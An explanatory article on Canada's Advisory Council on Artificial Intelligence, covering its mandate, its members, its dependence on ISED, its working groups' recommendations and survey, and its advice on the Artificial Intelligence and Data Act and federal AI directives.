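# Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence: mandate, members and advice

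## How the council was created and how it works

The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence is a group of experts from business, universities, public bodies and civil society who advise Canada's federal government on artificial intelligence (AI). The government created it in May 2019. Its members comment on policies that officials are preparing, discuss developments in the technology, and occasionally contribute to a published report. They cannot make rules or spend public money, and ministers do not have to follow their advice.

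The council still exists, although newer bodies now work alongside it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, runs it and lists it among the government's AI advisers. When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a separate National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026, ISED described the new body as an addition to the older council, not a replacement.

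### The 2017 strategy behind it

Canada had a national AI programme two years before it had an advisory council. According to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*, the programme began with a fear of losing researchers. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old startup that University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two graduate students. American companies then began hiring professors and students away from Canada. University administrators and company executives lobbied for public money, and the Liberal government included $125 million for the programme in its March 2017 budget.

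That money launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The government channelled it through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), whose role was to attract, keep and train AI researchers. Finance minister Bill Morneau promoted the funding on 30 March 2017 at the launch of the Vector Institute in Toronto, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The strategy supports Vector and two other national AI institutes, Mila in Montréal and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton.

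ISED oversees the strategy, while CIFAR administers the talent and research programmes, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0*. The first phase ran from 2017 to 2022 and concentrated on talent and research, according to ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. A second phase, with $443.8 million from the 2021 budget, added support for businesses that develop or use AI. So in 2019 the strategy was still mostly a programme for researchers, and the government asked the new council to work on business first.

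### The launch in May 2019

Navdeep Bains, then the minister in charge of ISED, announced the council on 14 May 2019 from Paris, where G7 digital ministers were meeting. The Government of Canada (2019) asked it to advise on how to build on the country's strengths in AI, identify opportunities for economic growth that benefits all Canadians, and ensure that advances in AI reflect the Canadian values of human rights, transparency and openness.

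The council's first tasks were to set up a working group on commercialising Canadian-owned AI and data analytics, and to advise on carrying out a joint statement on AI by Canada and France. It was also to support Canada's part in international forums such as the G7, the G20, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Economic Forum. ISED led the government's support for the council and shared the work with Global Affairs Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat (which sets administrative rules for the federal government) and the Privy Council Office (which serves the prime minister and cabinet).

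Bains named 15 founding members. Foteini Agrafioti, chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada, and Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of Mila, were the co-chairs.

| Background | Founding members and their posts in May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Research | Yoshua Bengio (Mila); Geoffrey Hinton (chief scientific advisor, Vector); Richard Sutton (chief science advisor, Amii); Elissa Strome (executive director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, CIFAR) |
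| Business | Foteini Agrafioti (Royal Bank of Canada); Pierre Boivin (president, Claridge); Natalie Cartwright (co-founder, Finn AI); Eli Fathi (co-founder, MindBridge Analytics); Jordan Kyriakidis (co-founder, QRA Corp) |
| Law and ethics | Marc-Antoine Dilhac (Université de Montréal); Ian Kerr (University of Ottawa); Teresa Scassa (University of Ottawa); AJung Moon (director, Open Roboethics Institute) |
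| Government | Mona Nemer (Canada's chief science advisor); Geneviève Tanguay (vice-president, National Research Council Canada) |

The members included Bengio and Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, as the Canadian technology news site BetaKit noted. All four research members had close ties to the existing programme, with posts at CIFAR or at one of the three institutes that the 2017 strategy supported. The largest group, with five seats, came from business. Going by the posts the government listed, nobody came from a trade union, a consumer group or an Indigenous organisation.

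### The terms of reference

The rules by which the council now works are in ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with eight subjects on which the council advises the minister and the government:

1. the state of AI in Canada, and what helps or hinders its adoption;
2. advances in AI technology and what they mean for Canadians, including investment in computing infrastructure;
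3. AI research, including research on AI safety (how to keep AI systems from causing harm);
4. the governance of AI, including technical standards;
5. the use of AI in the public sector;
6. wider social questions, such as jobs, culture, democracy and national security;
7. developments abroad that matter to Canada;
8. anything else relevant to government policy on AI.

With the eighth item there, almost nothing about AI falls outside the council's remit. What it actually discusses depends on who sets the agenda.

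The minister of innovation, science and industry appoints every member and chooses the co-chairs from among them. The terms call for people from industry, civil society and academia and for a mix of regions and perspectives, but they don't set the council's size or any group's share of the seats.

The council has individual members and ex officio members. The minister appoints individual members for two years and may renew them for two more. They are unpaid and serve in a personal capacity, so they may not speak for their employers. Ex officio members sit on the council because of the job they hold, stay for as long as they hold it, and may put forward their organisation's views.

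ISED's *Member biographies* do not label the ex officio seats, so outsiders cannot easily tell which members hold them. Bengio and Strome are both still listed more than seven years after the launch, although the terms limit individual members to four years. Strome runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, so an ex officio seat would make sense. Bengio may hold one too, or the government may have restarted the count when it renewed the council.

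All members must avoid real, potential and apparent conflicts of interest. They may not use their position for their own gain or anyone else's, and they are expected to recuse themselves from discussions where necessary. The secretariat records recusals in the minutes, but the public gets only summaries. ISED's *Meeting summaries* cover 11 meetings between November 2021 and June 2025, and none mentions a recusal or attributes an opinion to a named member. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the rule works, even though members advise on AI adoption and computing investment, from which several of their employers stand to gain.

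The terms provide for four to six meetings a year, or as many as policy requires, all by videoconference. ISED has published summaries of four meetings in 2022, five in 2023, none in 2024 and one in 2025. Every summary that gives a time shows a 90-minute meeting. At that length, four to six meetings give the council six to nine hours a year to discuss eight subjects, so any detailed work has to happen in working groups or among the staff.

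### How independent the council is

ISED serves as the council's secretariat and provides its staff. It prepares the agenda with the co-chairs, invites guests, writes the summaries, does research and drafts reports. It may also give direction on the programme of work and, after consulting the council, create working groups.

Officials have usually led the meetings as well. ISED names one of its officials as the chair in eight of the 11 summaries and identifies no chair in the other three. Under the terms, the co-chairs' duties are to liaise between members and ISED and to meet regularly with the secretariat or the deputy minister, the senior civil servant who heads the department. The terms do not list chairing council meetings among those duties.

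The council is most tightly controlled in what it publishes. Government may occasionally ask it to write or contribute to a report or discussion paper, which both the council and ISED must approve before publication. This gives members some protection, because ISED cannot issue a report in the council's name that they have rejected. But it also lets the department veto anything its advisers want to publish together, and the terms include no way to override that veto. The summaries record that the council approved one report, a study of Indigenous views on AI, in November 2023. They record no refusal by ISED, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a report the department had stopped would probably leave no public trace.

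There is a reasonable case for working this way. Officials can show the council draft policies while advice can still change them. In September 2022 the Treasury Board Secretariat brought members 12 proposed changes to its rules on automated decisions in government, and in June 2023 it brought draft guidance on how public servants should use generative AI. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service briefed the council on threats to AI research in November 2021. Departments would probably be warier of a body that could publish whatever it liked. Unpaid members with full-time jobs also need someone to do the research and drafting. The approval rule covers only joint reports, so members can still speak bluntly in meetings, and the terms contain no confidentiality clause stopping them from publishing their own opinions.

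One argument against ISED's influence over the council is that the department's priority is innovation and economic development, not public safety or trust. Tech Policy Press' *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right* made this argument against a plan to put ISED in charge of AI oversight under a proposed law, but it also applies to a council whose work ISED can steer. The department also has an interest in protecting the council's reputation. The Logic's *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group* reported that when a researcher criticised the distribution of federal AI funding, an ISED spokesperson cited the council as one example of how the government makes AI reflect Canadian values.

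The chief executives of Mila, Vector and Amii all sit on the council today, and under the 2021 budget each institute could receive up to $20 million over five years through the strategy that ISED leads. Some of the council's best-informed members therefore have a practical reason to stay on good terms with the department they advise, though this does not show that anyone has softened their advice.

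The council depends heavily on ISED's cooperation. At the first meeting of 2022, some members proposed a dedicated working group on how to modernise AI regulation, and ISED officials promised to develop a work plan with the co-chairs. No such group appears in the summaries of the next nine meetings, although officials did bring questions about regulation to the whole council that spring. ISED may have had good reasons for not pursuing the idea, or the members may have lost interest. Either way, the council could not have set up the group on its own authority under its current terms.

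Ireland set up an AI advisory council in January 2024 to give independent expert advice. The Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* lists among the council's functions a workplan of its own, in addition to answering requests from ministers. The Canadian terms do not contain the word "independent". Their rules are reasonable for a sounding board for officials but poorly suited to a public check on the government's AI policy, mainly because the same department can draft a report, direct the work behind it and decide whether anyone outside may read it.

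### From the 2019 mandate to the current terms

The three purposes set in 2019 were mostly about strengths, growth and values. The current terms are more concrete and include AI safety, computing infrastructure and national security, none of which the government named in its original statement of the mandate. ISED still introduces the council to the public in nearly the same words as in 2019, and that description leaves out about half of what the council is now supposed to cover.

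The council's terms may have changed more than its work did. Members discussed technical standards in the council's first year, according to ISED's *Annual report 2019–20*. They took up research security in 2021, and safety research and Canadian-controlled computing power in November 2023. The published terms are undated, so it is unclear whether they followed these discussions or prompted some of them.

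The best guess is that the current terms date from March 2025, when the government overhauled the council's membership, but it is only a guess. The two-year renewable appointment is older, since ISED's *Annual report 2020–21* confirms that the first members already had it. But the terms refer to the minister of innovation, science and industry, whereas Bains was minister of innovation, science and economic development at the launch, so the present wording must be later than that. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*, reported that the new members would help advise on obstacles to AI adoption and on building and using computing infrastructure, which are the first subject in the current terms and part of the second. However, the official announcement, Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*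 (2025), repeated the 2019 purposes and did not mention new terms.

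## Advice on business use and public awareness, 2019 to 2023

The council gave its most detailed advice through two working groups, which both included people from outside the council. The Commercialization Working Group studied how Canadian businesses could profit from AI. The Public Awareness Working Group studied what people in Canada knew and thought about AI, and how the government should talk with them about it. Both groups published specific recommendations, so readers can compare these with what the government did.

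### The Commercialization Working Group

The commercialisation group began work in August 2019. Its co-chairs were Foteini Agrafioti, who also co-chaired the council, and John Shannon of the National Research Council's Industrial Research Assistance Program. According to ISED, the group had to work out how to turn Canadian research into valuable and responsible products, get more businesses to use AI, and help Canadian AI firms grow quickly.

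Six of the other nine members came from business: Jodie Wallis of Accenture, Eric Bukovinsky of Yaletown Venture Partners, Ted Graham of General Motors, Dornoosh Zonoobi of MEDO.ai, Wellington Holbrook of ATB Financial and Carolina Bessega of Stradigi AI. The other three were Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto, Marc-Antoine Dilhac of the Université de Montréal and Stéphane Létourneau of Mila. Counting Agrafioti of the Royal Bank, seven of the 11 people in the group came from business.

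The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence's *Commercialization Working Group Final Report*, completed in February 2020, argued that Canada had excellent researchers but few businesses using AI, and little time before foreign competitors caught up. It made ten recommendations under five headings and did not estimate the cost of any of them.

Under "People", the group wanted work placements and training programmes with an AI stream, so that companies with a lot of data would hire skilled students and try a first project. It also wanted the government to expand the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, fund it over a longer cycle and consider letting its funding cover the transfer of research into companies.

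"Policy" covered intellectual property, regulation and data. The group proposed that Mila, Vector and Amii explain to firms and researchers why patents matter, and study how a surge of foreign patents was affecting Canada. It asked the government to recognise industry standards, codes of practice and certificates in law, so that companies could cite them as evidence that they had met their legal duties. Because small firms struggle to get enough good data to train AI systems, it suggested legal rules for data trusts (bodies that manage shared data on behalf of others) or public money for secure national data platforms.

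The "Program" recommendations were meant to create customers for AI. Companies would get incentives to work with AI researchers on a specific business problem. The government would reserve money for AI within existing schemes such as the Strategic Innovation Fund. It would also buy more AI, which would give young Canadian firms a first customer to point to when seeking others. "Podium" had one proposal, a "Made-in-Canada AI" campaign to show executives where other companies had used the technology successfully.

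"Platform" was about computing power. The group noted that the government was already investing in high-performance computing for academics, and argued that start-ups and smaller firms needed affordable access too. It asked for a national computing strategy that served both academics and businesses, and for incentives to invest in infrastructure so that small firms would have an alternative to the dominant cloud companies.

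### How the requests compare with Budget 2021

Fourteen months later, in April 2021, the government announced the second phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. ISED listed five spending items, which add up to the $443.8 million total, and wrote that several "strongly link" to the working group's recommendations. Some do, but more than half of the recommendations have no matching item.

| What the working group asked for | Nearest item in the AI strategy's 2021 budget | Did the item meet the request? |
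|---|---|---|
| A larger AI strategy with a longer funding cycle and a role in knowledge transfer | $162.2 million over ten years for talent; $48 million over five years for CIFAR's research, training and knowledge-sharing programmes | Yes |
| A network and incentives to bring researchers and companies together | $185 million over five years for commercialising AI innovations and research | Partly |
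| Legal recognition of standards, codes and certificates | $8.6 million over five years for developing AI standards and encouraging their adoption | Partly |
| A computing strategy for industry as well as academia | $40 million over five years for researchers at the three national institutes | For researchers only |
| Work placements and skills programmes; help with intellectual property; access to data; AI money in existing schemes and government purchasing; a publicity campaign; alternatives to the big cloud companies | None | No |

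The clearest match is the expansion of the strategy. The talent money runs for ten years, whereas the strategy's first phase lasted five. The $185 million is harder to judge because "commercialization" describes almost everything the group wanted, and ISED's list does not specify how much would go to joint projects between researchers and companies. The standards money paid for work that the group's proposal depended on, but only Parliament or a regulator could make a standard legally binding. Other parts of the budget may have helped with skills or patents without being labelled as AI spending, so the last row of the table applies only to the AI strategy.

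The budget departed from the working group's advice most plainly on computing. The group had asked for help for start-ups and small firms in addition to existing support for academics, but the government gave the new money to academics. Council members raised the need for Canadian-controlled computing again in November 2023. In December 2024 the government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which included a fund to help smaller businesses pay for computing. By then the working group's request was almost five years old, and the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) had given ministers many other reasons to act on it.

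In the same annual report, ISED also called the advice of the council and its working group "critical in realizing this next phase of AI investment in Canada". The timing is consistent with this, since the working group's recommendations went to the minister, Navdeep Bains, in early 2020, well before the budget.

However, the first phase of the strategy was due to end in 2022, so the government had to decide on a renewal whether or not a working group had asked for one. CIFAR and the three institutes also had good reason to want more money and could make their own case for it. The table doesn't support ISED's claim either, because the government funded the requests that almost any adviser on Canadian AI would have made and left out most of the distinctive ones, such as data trusts and competition in cloud computing. None of the five sums can have come from the group's report, which contains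 no dollar figures.

Showing that the advice caused the spending would require internal government documents. ISED's budget proposals from before and after February 2020 would be the most useful, because they would show whether anything changed once the recommendations arrived. Other good evidence would be a briefing note that based a programme's design on the group's report, or an account from finance officials of what they would have funded otherwise. Without such evidence, it is fair to call the budget "consistent with the advice", but "critical" is an assertion by the department that runs the council.

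### The Global Partnership on AI

The council also helped with a diplomatic project, the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of plans for an international body of AI experts that Canada and France announced in June 2018. ISED credits the council with helping to shape the partnership's founding declaration and terms of reference, commenting on the mandates of its working groups, and recommending Canadians to serve on them. The four groups dealt with innovation and commercialisation, the future of work, data governance and responsible AI. Yoshua Bengio, the council's other co-chair, became co-chair of the responsible AI group and reported back to the council on its projects, which included cataloguing responsible AI initiatives and studying whether social media recommendations polarise opinion. Canada took over as chair of the partnership for 2020–21. The council had unusually direct access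 to the people drafting the partnership's documents, but ISED's annual reports do not identify any wording that its members changed.

### The Public Awareness Working Group and its survey

The council launched its second working group in January 2020, paused it soon afterwards because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and resumed it in June. Dilhac, a philosopher who had led the scientific committee behind the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI, co-chaired it with Catherine Riddell, CIFAR's vice-president for strategic communications. Elissa Strome, also of CIFAR, replaced Riddell in November 2021. The biographies in the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence's *Public Awareness Working Group* show that most other members worked for AI organisations, business associations or charities that teach children science and coding, and that none worked for an Indigenous organisation.

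The group's mandate was to raise public awareness and "foster trust in AI". These aims can conflict, since people who learn more about a technology may reasonably trust it less. The group evidently saw this problem, because its final report rejected the idea of manufacturing approval for AI. It planned to run a survey, hold public workshops on the questions that divided people, and then advise the government on how to continue the discussion.

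ISED hired the polling company Nanos Research for the survey, at a cost of $24,374.10. Nanos questioned 1,222 adults online in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The results are in Nanos Research's *Views of Canadians on Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- 73% called themselves familiar or somewhat familiar with AI, but only 55% did in Quebec. Fewer than 5% of those who knew of AI had heard about it at school, and fewer than 5% at work.
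- 47% expected AI to have a positive effect on Canada over the next five years, and 7% expected a negative one. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 39% and 10%.
- 69% agreed or somewhat agreed that AI could harm society.
- Law enforcement caused the most concern of 15 areas of life, at 48%, followed by labour and the workforce at 45%.
- 73% were interested or somewhat interested in learning more.

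Nanos labelled every score from 7 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 "very positive". ISED's much-repeated finding that Canadians were nearly seven times more likely to expect a very positive effect than a very negative one therefore counts many people who were only mildly hopeful as very positive.

The knowledge test was even weaker. All six everyday technologies it listed used AI, and Nanos counted nine of the 11 possible abilities of AI as real, so someone who ticked every box without reading would have scored 6 out of 6 and 9 out of 11. On average, respondents recognised 4.2 of the technologies as using AI and judged 7 of the abilities correctly, which Nanos and the working group found encouraging.

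The sample also limits what the survey can show. Nanos used a non-probability panel, made up of people who had signed up to answer online surveys rather than people picked at random from the population, so no margin of error can be calculated. It weighted the answers to match the census by age, gender and region, but that can't correct for other differences between people who join online panels and people who don't, such as comfort with computers, an obvious concern in a survey about AI. Nanos argued that a large, well-maintained panel can still be used for general population surveys. The broad findings, such as the worry about policing, are probably sound, but the exact percentages are less reliable, especially for small groups such as the 120 respondents from Saskatchewan and Manitoba.

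### The Open Dialogue workshops

From 30 March to 13 May 2021, the working group held 19 online workshops with CIFAR and Algora Lab, Dilhac's research group at the Université de Montréal. *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (ISED, 2022), the working group's final report, gives the fullest account. The workshops drew 437 people, with 288 in 13 sessions for the general public and 149 in six sessions for secondary school pupils. In the public sessions, participants split into groups of six to ten, discussed a fictional story about AI, agreed on its three most important ethical issues and chose three recommendations.

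One story takes place in Montréal in 2028, where police use a crime-prediction system called AISurQar. Recorded crime has fallen by 13%, though perhaps only because people now trust the system and report fewer crimes. One evening, cameras detect a crowd near a youth centre in an "at-risk" neighbourhood, and the system recommends sending 15 officers. They find young people playing soccer and celebrating the end of exams. The officers can see that nothing is wrong, but they follow the recommendation and make everyone leave.

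Stories like this got stronger reactions than the survey did. In all nine discussions of law enforcement, participants called for strict control of AI for mass surveillance and crime prediction and wanted humans to make the decisions. Some wanted a complete ban. Participants worried that systems would be inaccurate and that officials would defer to a system even when they disagreed with it. Bias and discrimination came up as a key issue in every sector.

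At the end of the public sessions, 74% of those polled thought AI's social benefits were significant, but only 42% thought the benefits outweighed the negative effects; 17% disagreed and 41% had no opinion. 71% thought AI could be trusted if public authorities regulated it in proportion to the risk, which is the most useful result for a government. The organisers pooled answers from people who had discussed very different stories, and some participants objected that their answers depended on which system and rules they had in mind.

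The participants were also far from typical. The working group had invited more than 350 community organisations, but 91% of the adults who gave their education had a university degree, and only one had neither a degree nor a college diploma. The public sessions had no participants from four of the ten provinces or any of the three territories. Most of the youth sessions were in Montréal, and an all-girls school hosted three of the six. The working group acknowledged these gaps and blamed the pandemic, the three-hour length of the workshops, poor internet connections and its own lack of existing relationships with communities. It also acknowledged that it had failed to arrange any workshops for Indigenous people.

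### The recommendations and their late publication

The working group made eight recommendations to the government:

1. Fund a national network, with its own secretariat, to share teaching materials and help communities run their own discussions of AI.
2. Add questions about AI to regular national surveys, such as the Canadian Internet Use Survey.
3. Endorse and promote a free online course on AI that gives people a certificate.
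4. Hold public dialogues on which uses of AI serve the public interest, and consult communities before making policy on AI in law enforcement.
5. Run a long publicity campaign, with advertising, competitions and grants for local groups.
6. Pay for a ten-year strategy on equity, diversity, inclusion and accessibility, to cover costs such as outreach, translation and internet access.
7. Support affordable high-speed internet everywhere in Canada.
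8. Promote public engagement and the "Canadian model" of responsible AI abroad.

The proposals vary a lot in how much they would change. The government was already expanding high-speed internet, so the group mainly added a suggestion to judge success by how many rural people use the service rather than how many could. The survey proposal is concrete and cheap, but the group wanted to measure progress by a fall in "unsure" answers, which would count a switch from "unsure" to a wrong answer as progress. In the Nanos survey, 28% of respondents rated AI good or very good at identifying human bias, although the answer key rated it very poor.

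The group's fifth recommendation also asked the council to become more open by publishing summaries of its meetings. ISED's published summaries begin with the November 2021 meeting, where the co-chairs presented their initial findings. The government may have followed this recommendation most directly, although the summaries could have been planned already.

ISED had promised the final report for summer 2021. It carries a 2022 copyright date, but its opening message mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, so the co-chairs were still working on the text at the end of that year. ISED later referred to it as a report from January 2023, while the main page of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence's *Public Awareness Working Group* says it was published in February 2023. The public therefore got the report about a year and a half late. The delay mattered less inside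 government, because council members and officials had heard the main recommendations in November 2021.

### What followed in 2023

The council discussed the group's work twice in 2023. In June it supported three priorities the group had drawn from its report: public awareness campaigns, funding for AI initiatives (especially in rural areas), and deep engagement with citizens on key policies. The co-chairs were to put these in a letter to the minister. Neither the letter nor a reply appears in the three later meeting summaries.

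One of the working group's recommendations did lead to a public course. On 15 August 2023, CIFAR launched Destination AI, a free course in English and French that takes less than a day and ends with a certificate (CIFAR, 2023). Its teachers include the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. CIFAR said the course "answers that call" from the working group, and it does fit the group's description well. It is much shorter than Elements of AI, a Finnish course of about 50 hours that the group had considered as a model but thought too long for many working people.

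The course is better evidence of CIFAR's commitment than of the council's influence on government. Co-chairs Riddell and Strome were both from CIFAR, and Strome was promoting the course as head of CIFAR's AI strategy while still listed as co-chair of the group that had recommended it. CIFAR runs that strategy with federal money, but its announcement did not mention a government decision to commission or endorse the course.

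The group's remaining task was to consult Indigenous people. The council had extended the group's mandate for this purpose in November 2021, and the group hired the firm Resurgence LLP to hold the sessions. Resurgence presented its final report on 24 November 2023. The working group endorsed the report, the council approved it, and ISED announced that it would appear on the group's web page in winter 2024.

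In May 2026 that page still stated that a further report on Indigenous engagement "will follow", so the report appears to have remained unpublished more than two years after the council approved it. ISED has given no public reason. The council's current terms require ISED to approve reports as well, but the meeting summary records no separate decision by the department. The people whom Resurgence consulted had been left out of the first round, and the working group had promised not to repeat that omission. Without the report, neither they nor the public can check what the government heard from them.

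## Advice on AI regulation and the failed AI bill, 2020 to 2025

The council argued for AI laws about two years before the government proposed one. During its first year, members met the CIO Strategy Council, an accredited body that develops technical standards. The advisory council's members said that industry standards were valuable but could not build public trust by themselves, and that "regulation and legislation have to play a key role", according to ISED's annual report for 2019–20.

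In February 2020 the council discussed more detailed proposals with the Privacy Commissioner, who oversees federal privacy law. The commissioner's office was considering a right to an explanation for people affected by automated decisions, a duty to make data and algorithms traceable, and penalties for re-identifying people in anonymised data. It was also considering how companies could use personal data when asking for consent was impractical. ISED listed these topics without recording which the members supported, so the council's advice to the commissioner is unknown.

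### Who led the renewed council

The government renewed the council in November 2021. At the next meeting, in February 2022, the co-chairs proposed that the council play "an early and active role" in AI policy and advise other departments as well as ISED, according to ISED's summary.

Some accounts name Foteini Agrafioti, one of the founding co-chairs, and Rémi Quirion, Québec's chief scientist, as co-chairs after the council's renewal. A report on 2023–24 from Quirion's own office does not confirm this (Chief Scientist of Québec, 2025). It describes his AI work, including a meeting with Québec's deputy ministers and a contribution to a provincial report on preparing for AI, but does not mention the federal council. Yoshua Bengio may have stayed on as co-chair instead. An MP addressed him by that title after the renewal, according to a committee transcript on openparliament.ca, a website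 that republishes parliamentary debates. But the MP was asking about the council's annual report and may have taken the title from an old report.

Without the co-chairs' names, the public cannot tell who helped ISED choose what the council discussed while the government was preparing its AI bill.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law for businesses, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. For example, if the government classed software that ranks job applicants as high-impact, a firm selling it would have had to check it for bias.

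The original bill left that classification and most other details to regulations that the government would write later. ISED expected consultations on the first regulations to take about two years after the bill became law. An AI and Data Commissioner within ISED would help enforce the act.

In November 2023 the government proposed extensive amendments to the bill, which the House of Commons industry committee was studying. AIDA lapsed with all other unfinished government bills when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

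### What members said before the bill

Officials consulted the council about AI regulation three times in the months before the government tabled AIDA. In the first consultation, in February 2022, Global Affairs Canada asked how Canada should respond to the European Union's draft AI rules. Members raised intellectual property, third-party testing, international standards and the barriers facing small Canadian companies.

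In March ISED asked how to strengthen privacy protections while supporting responsible innovation. Members were concerned that consent rules burden individuals, who have to manage how AI systems analyse their data. They noted that regulation usually treats data rights as individual, whereas Indigenous communities often focus on community rights. They wanted firms to document the data, algorithms and training information behind their systems. Some also preferred the word "justification" (roughly, giving acceptable reasons for a decision) to "explainability" (roughly, showing how a system reached it).

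The May meeting dealt most directly with the content of the bill. ISED asked members to discuss how to define AI, which systems are high-risk, and what a company's responsible AI programme should include. Members favoured a broad definition because no clear line separates AI from other complex computing. They advised against regulating a fixed list of harms and suggested a more flexible system, perhaps with certification standards and licensed certifiers. They also wanted audits that small companies could manage. They warned that auditing would be difficult because companies guard their code and data so closely that an auditor may not know what to ask for.

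All three themes reappeared in AIDA a few weeks later. This is only weak evidence of the council's influence, because ISED officials had chosen the themes and had little time left to change the bill. The meeting summary also does not mention a draft text.

### What members said about the bill

The council's most detailed discussion of AIDA came in February 2023, eight months after the government tabled it. Members thought the bill focused too much on how companies develop AI and too little on misuse. ISED replied that the bill did cover systems in use. It said a developer would have to document and reduce the risks of a system's intended use, and if someone then misused the system, the person managing its operation would be liable.

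Members asked whether the bill would cover collective and environmental harms as well as harms to individuals. ISED was still considering this, but wanted clear obligations that didn't overlap with existing rules. The distinction matters because a system can damage a community even if no one person can prove a serious loss.

AIDA also overlapped with privacy law. It had its own rules on anonymised data, and members asked why these were not in the privacy half of Bill C-27, where the Privacy Commissioner would have some oversight. ISED answered that the rules would assure Canadians that companies were handling data properly when putting it to a sensitive use, but that answer did not explain why the rules belonged in AIDA. Members also warned that AIDA might intrude on provincial powers, particularly over health data. ISED put that issue off until the committee stage.

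Finally, some feared that waiting two years for enforceable rules would discourage investment in Canadian AI. ISED accepted that the delay could shrink the market, and suggested working on standards and codes in the meantime.

By April 2023 the discussion had become more urgent. ChatGPT had been out for less than five months, and a widely publicised open letter had just warned about the dangers of giant AI experiments. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, came to ask how the government should respond. Members called for faster regulation and for action beyond Bill C-27, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated material, and suggested taxing systems that replace human workers. But there was concern that the letter made AI look bad, and members said start-ups feared that AIDA would make even small experiments expensive and drive away talent.

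These demands were hard to satisfy together, because the quickest way to pass a law was to leave the details until later, which made it hard for start-ups to know what they would have to do. At the same meeting, members discussed a criticism that AIDA was "merely a placeholder for regulation" and the importance of publicly advocating its swift passage. Public advocacy would have been an odd job for a body meant to advise the government on its policies, and the summary records no decision to take it on.

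At the November 2023 meeting, members discussed AI safety. They wanted more money for safety research, rules that gave companies a reason to show their systems were safe, and high-quality evaluations (tests of what a system can do and how it might cause harm). They also stressed that a regulator would need enough skilled staff. ISED explained that AIDA could include criminal liability and orders prohibiting a system, but that a sophisticated regulatory regime was hard to build quickly. The summary does not mention the amendments the government proposed that month.

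### How far the amendments matched the advice

Several of the amendments fit what council members had said, and witnesses described some of them to the House of Commons industry committee on 7 December 2023. Alexandre Shee, an AI executive, noted that companies would have to keep records of the data they used, which is close to the documentation that council members had requested in March 2022. Ashley Casovan, who worked on AI governance at the International Association of Privacy Professionals, described new classes of high-impact systems, which partly addressed the "placeholder" criticism.

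The amendments partly addressed the council's concerns about auditing. Casovan said they covered audits by the commissioner's office, but wanted companies to be audited regularly, as they are for their finances, rather than after a problem appeared. The witnesses reported no changes that addressed the council's concerns about collective harms, provincial powers or the two-year delay.

Not all the matches can be credited to the council. ISED had told members in February 2023 that it was already preparing to explain how it would define high-impact systems. It had also heard from many companies, academics and associations by then, and some of them probably raised the same problems. The meeting summaries do not link particular amendments to particular advice, so they do not show which changes came from the council.

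### Rules and codes outside the bill

The council also advised on three sets of rules that did not depend on Parliament. The most important was the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs how federal departments use automated systems to make or support decisions about people. AIDA would not have applied to the federal government, an omission the Conservative MP Ryan Williams complained about in committee, and the directive partly filled that gap.

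When the Treasury Board Secretariat proposed extending the directive to departments' internal services in September 2022, members supported the revision but questioned some of its assumptions. A strict demand for explanations may favour systems that are easier to explain but less accurate. The directive already required a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases, and members doubted that this was always realistic or effective. Checking every case may cancel out the time saved by automation, and a reviewer without the right training may miss the system's mistakes.

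Members also suggested that systems report a confidence level for each result, and that explanations show how different information would have changed the decision. Someone refused a benefit might learn that they would have received it if their reported income had been lower. Members wanted people to be able to challenge decisions, and asked whether the experts reviewing these systems would be independent.

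In June 2023 the Secretariat presented draft guidance to the council for public servants using generative AI. Its principles were that use should be fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. Members generally supported it, but asked whether it would apply to systems the public uses directly. They expected the technology to change quickly, so they wanted guidance that officials could easily revise. They also suggested that later versions might require outside validation of AI models.

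The third was a voluntary code of conduct for companies working with generative AI, which the government wanted as a stopgap until AIDA passed. ISED had already collected the council's comments on the code, and in September 2023 it asked members how well it had used those comments. This is the clearest case in the summaries of officials returning to the council to discuss how they had used its advice.

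Members still wanted changes. They argued that the code should not treat unfairness as purely a data problem, because a model's design can also cause it. They wanted the code to cover organisations other than firms, and questioned requirements tied to a system's "release", since developers often release systems in stages. They also asked how the government would measure success and what incentive companies had to comply with the code, which nobody could enforce. The government issued the code before the end of the month, leaving little time for changes.

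### Whether the council prompted the bill

At the December 2023 committee meeting, Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull gave the council much more credit than the meeting summaries do. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #102 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he said the bill grew out of advice from the minister's "AI advisory committee", which he described as a group of industry experts. He also mentioned a Facebook whistle-blower's revelations as part of the background.

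Turnbull almost certainly meant the council, although business people were only the largest group among its founding members. The best evidence for the claim is the council's early advice that legislation had to play a key role. Its commercialisation working group had also asked for legal recognition of AI standards, and in February 2022 some members proposed exploring models of AI regulation. But none of this was a recommendation for a bill like AIDA. The council may have made one privately, especially before November 2021, when the published meeting summaries begin. The public evidence indicates that the council supported regulation and commented on ISED's ideas, but not that it started the bill.

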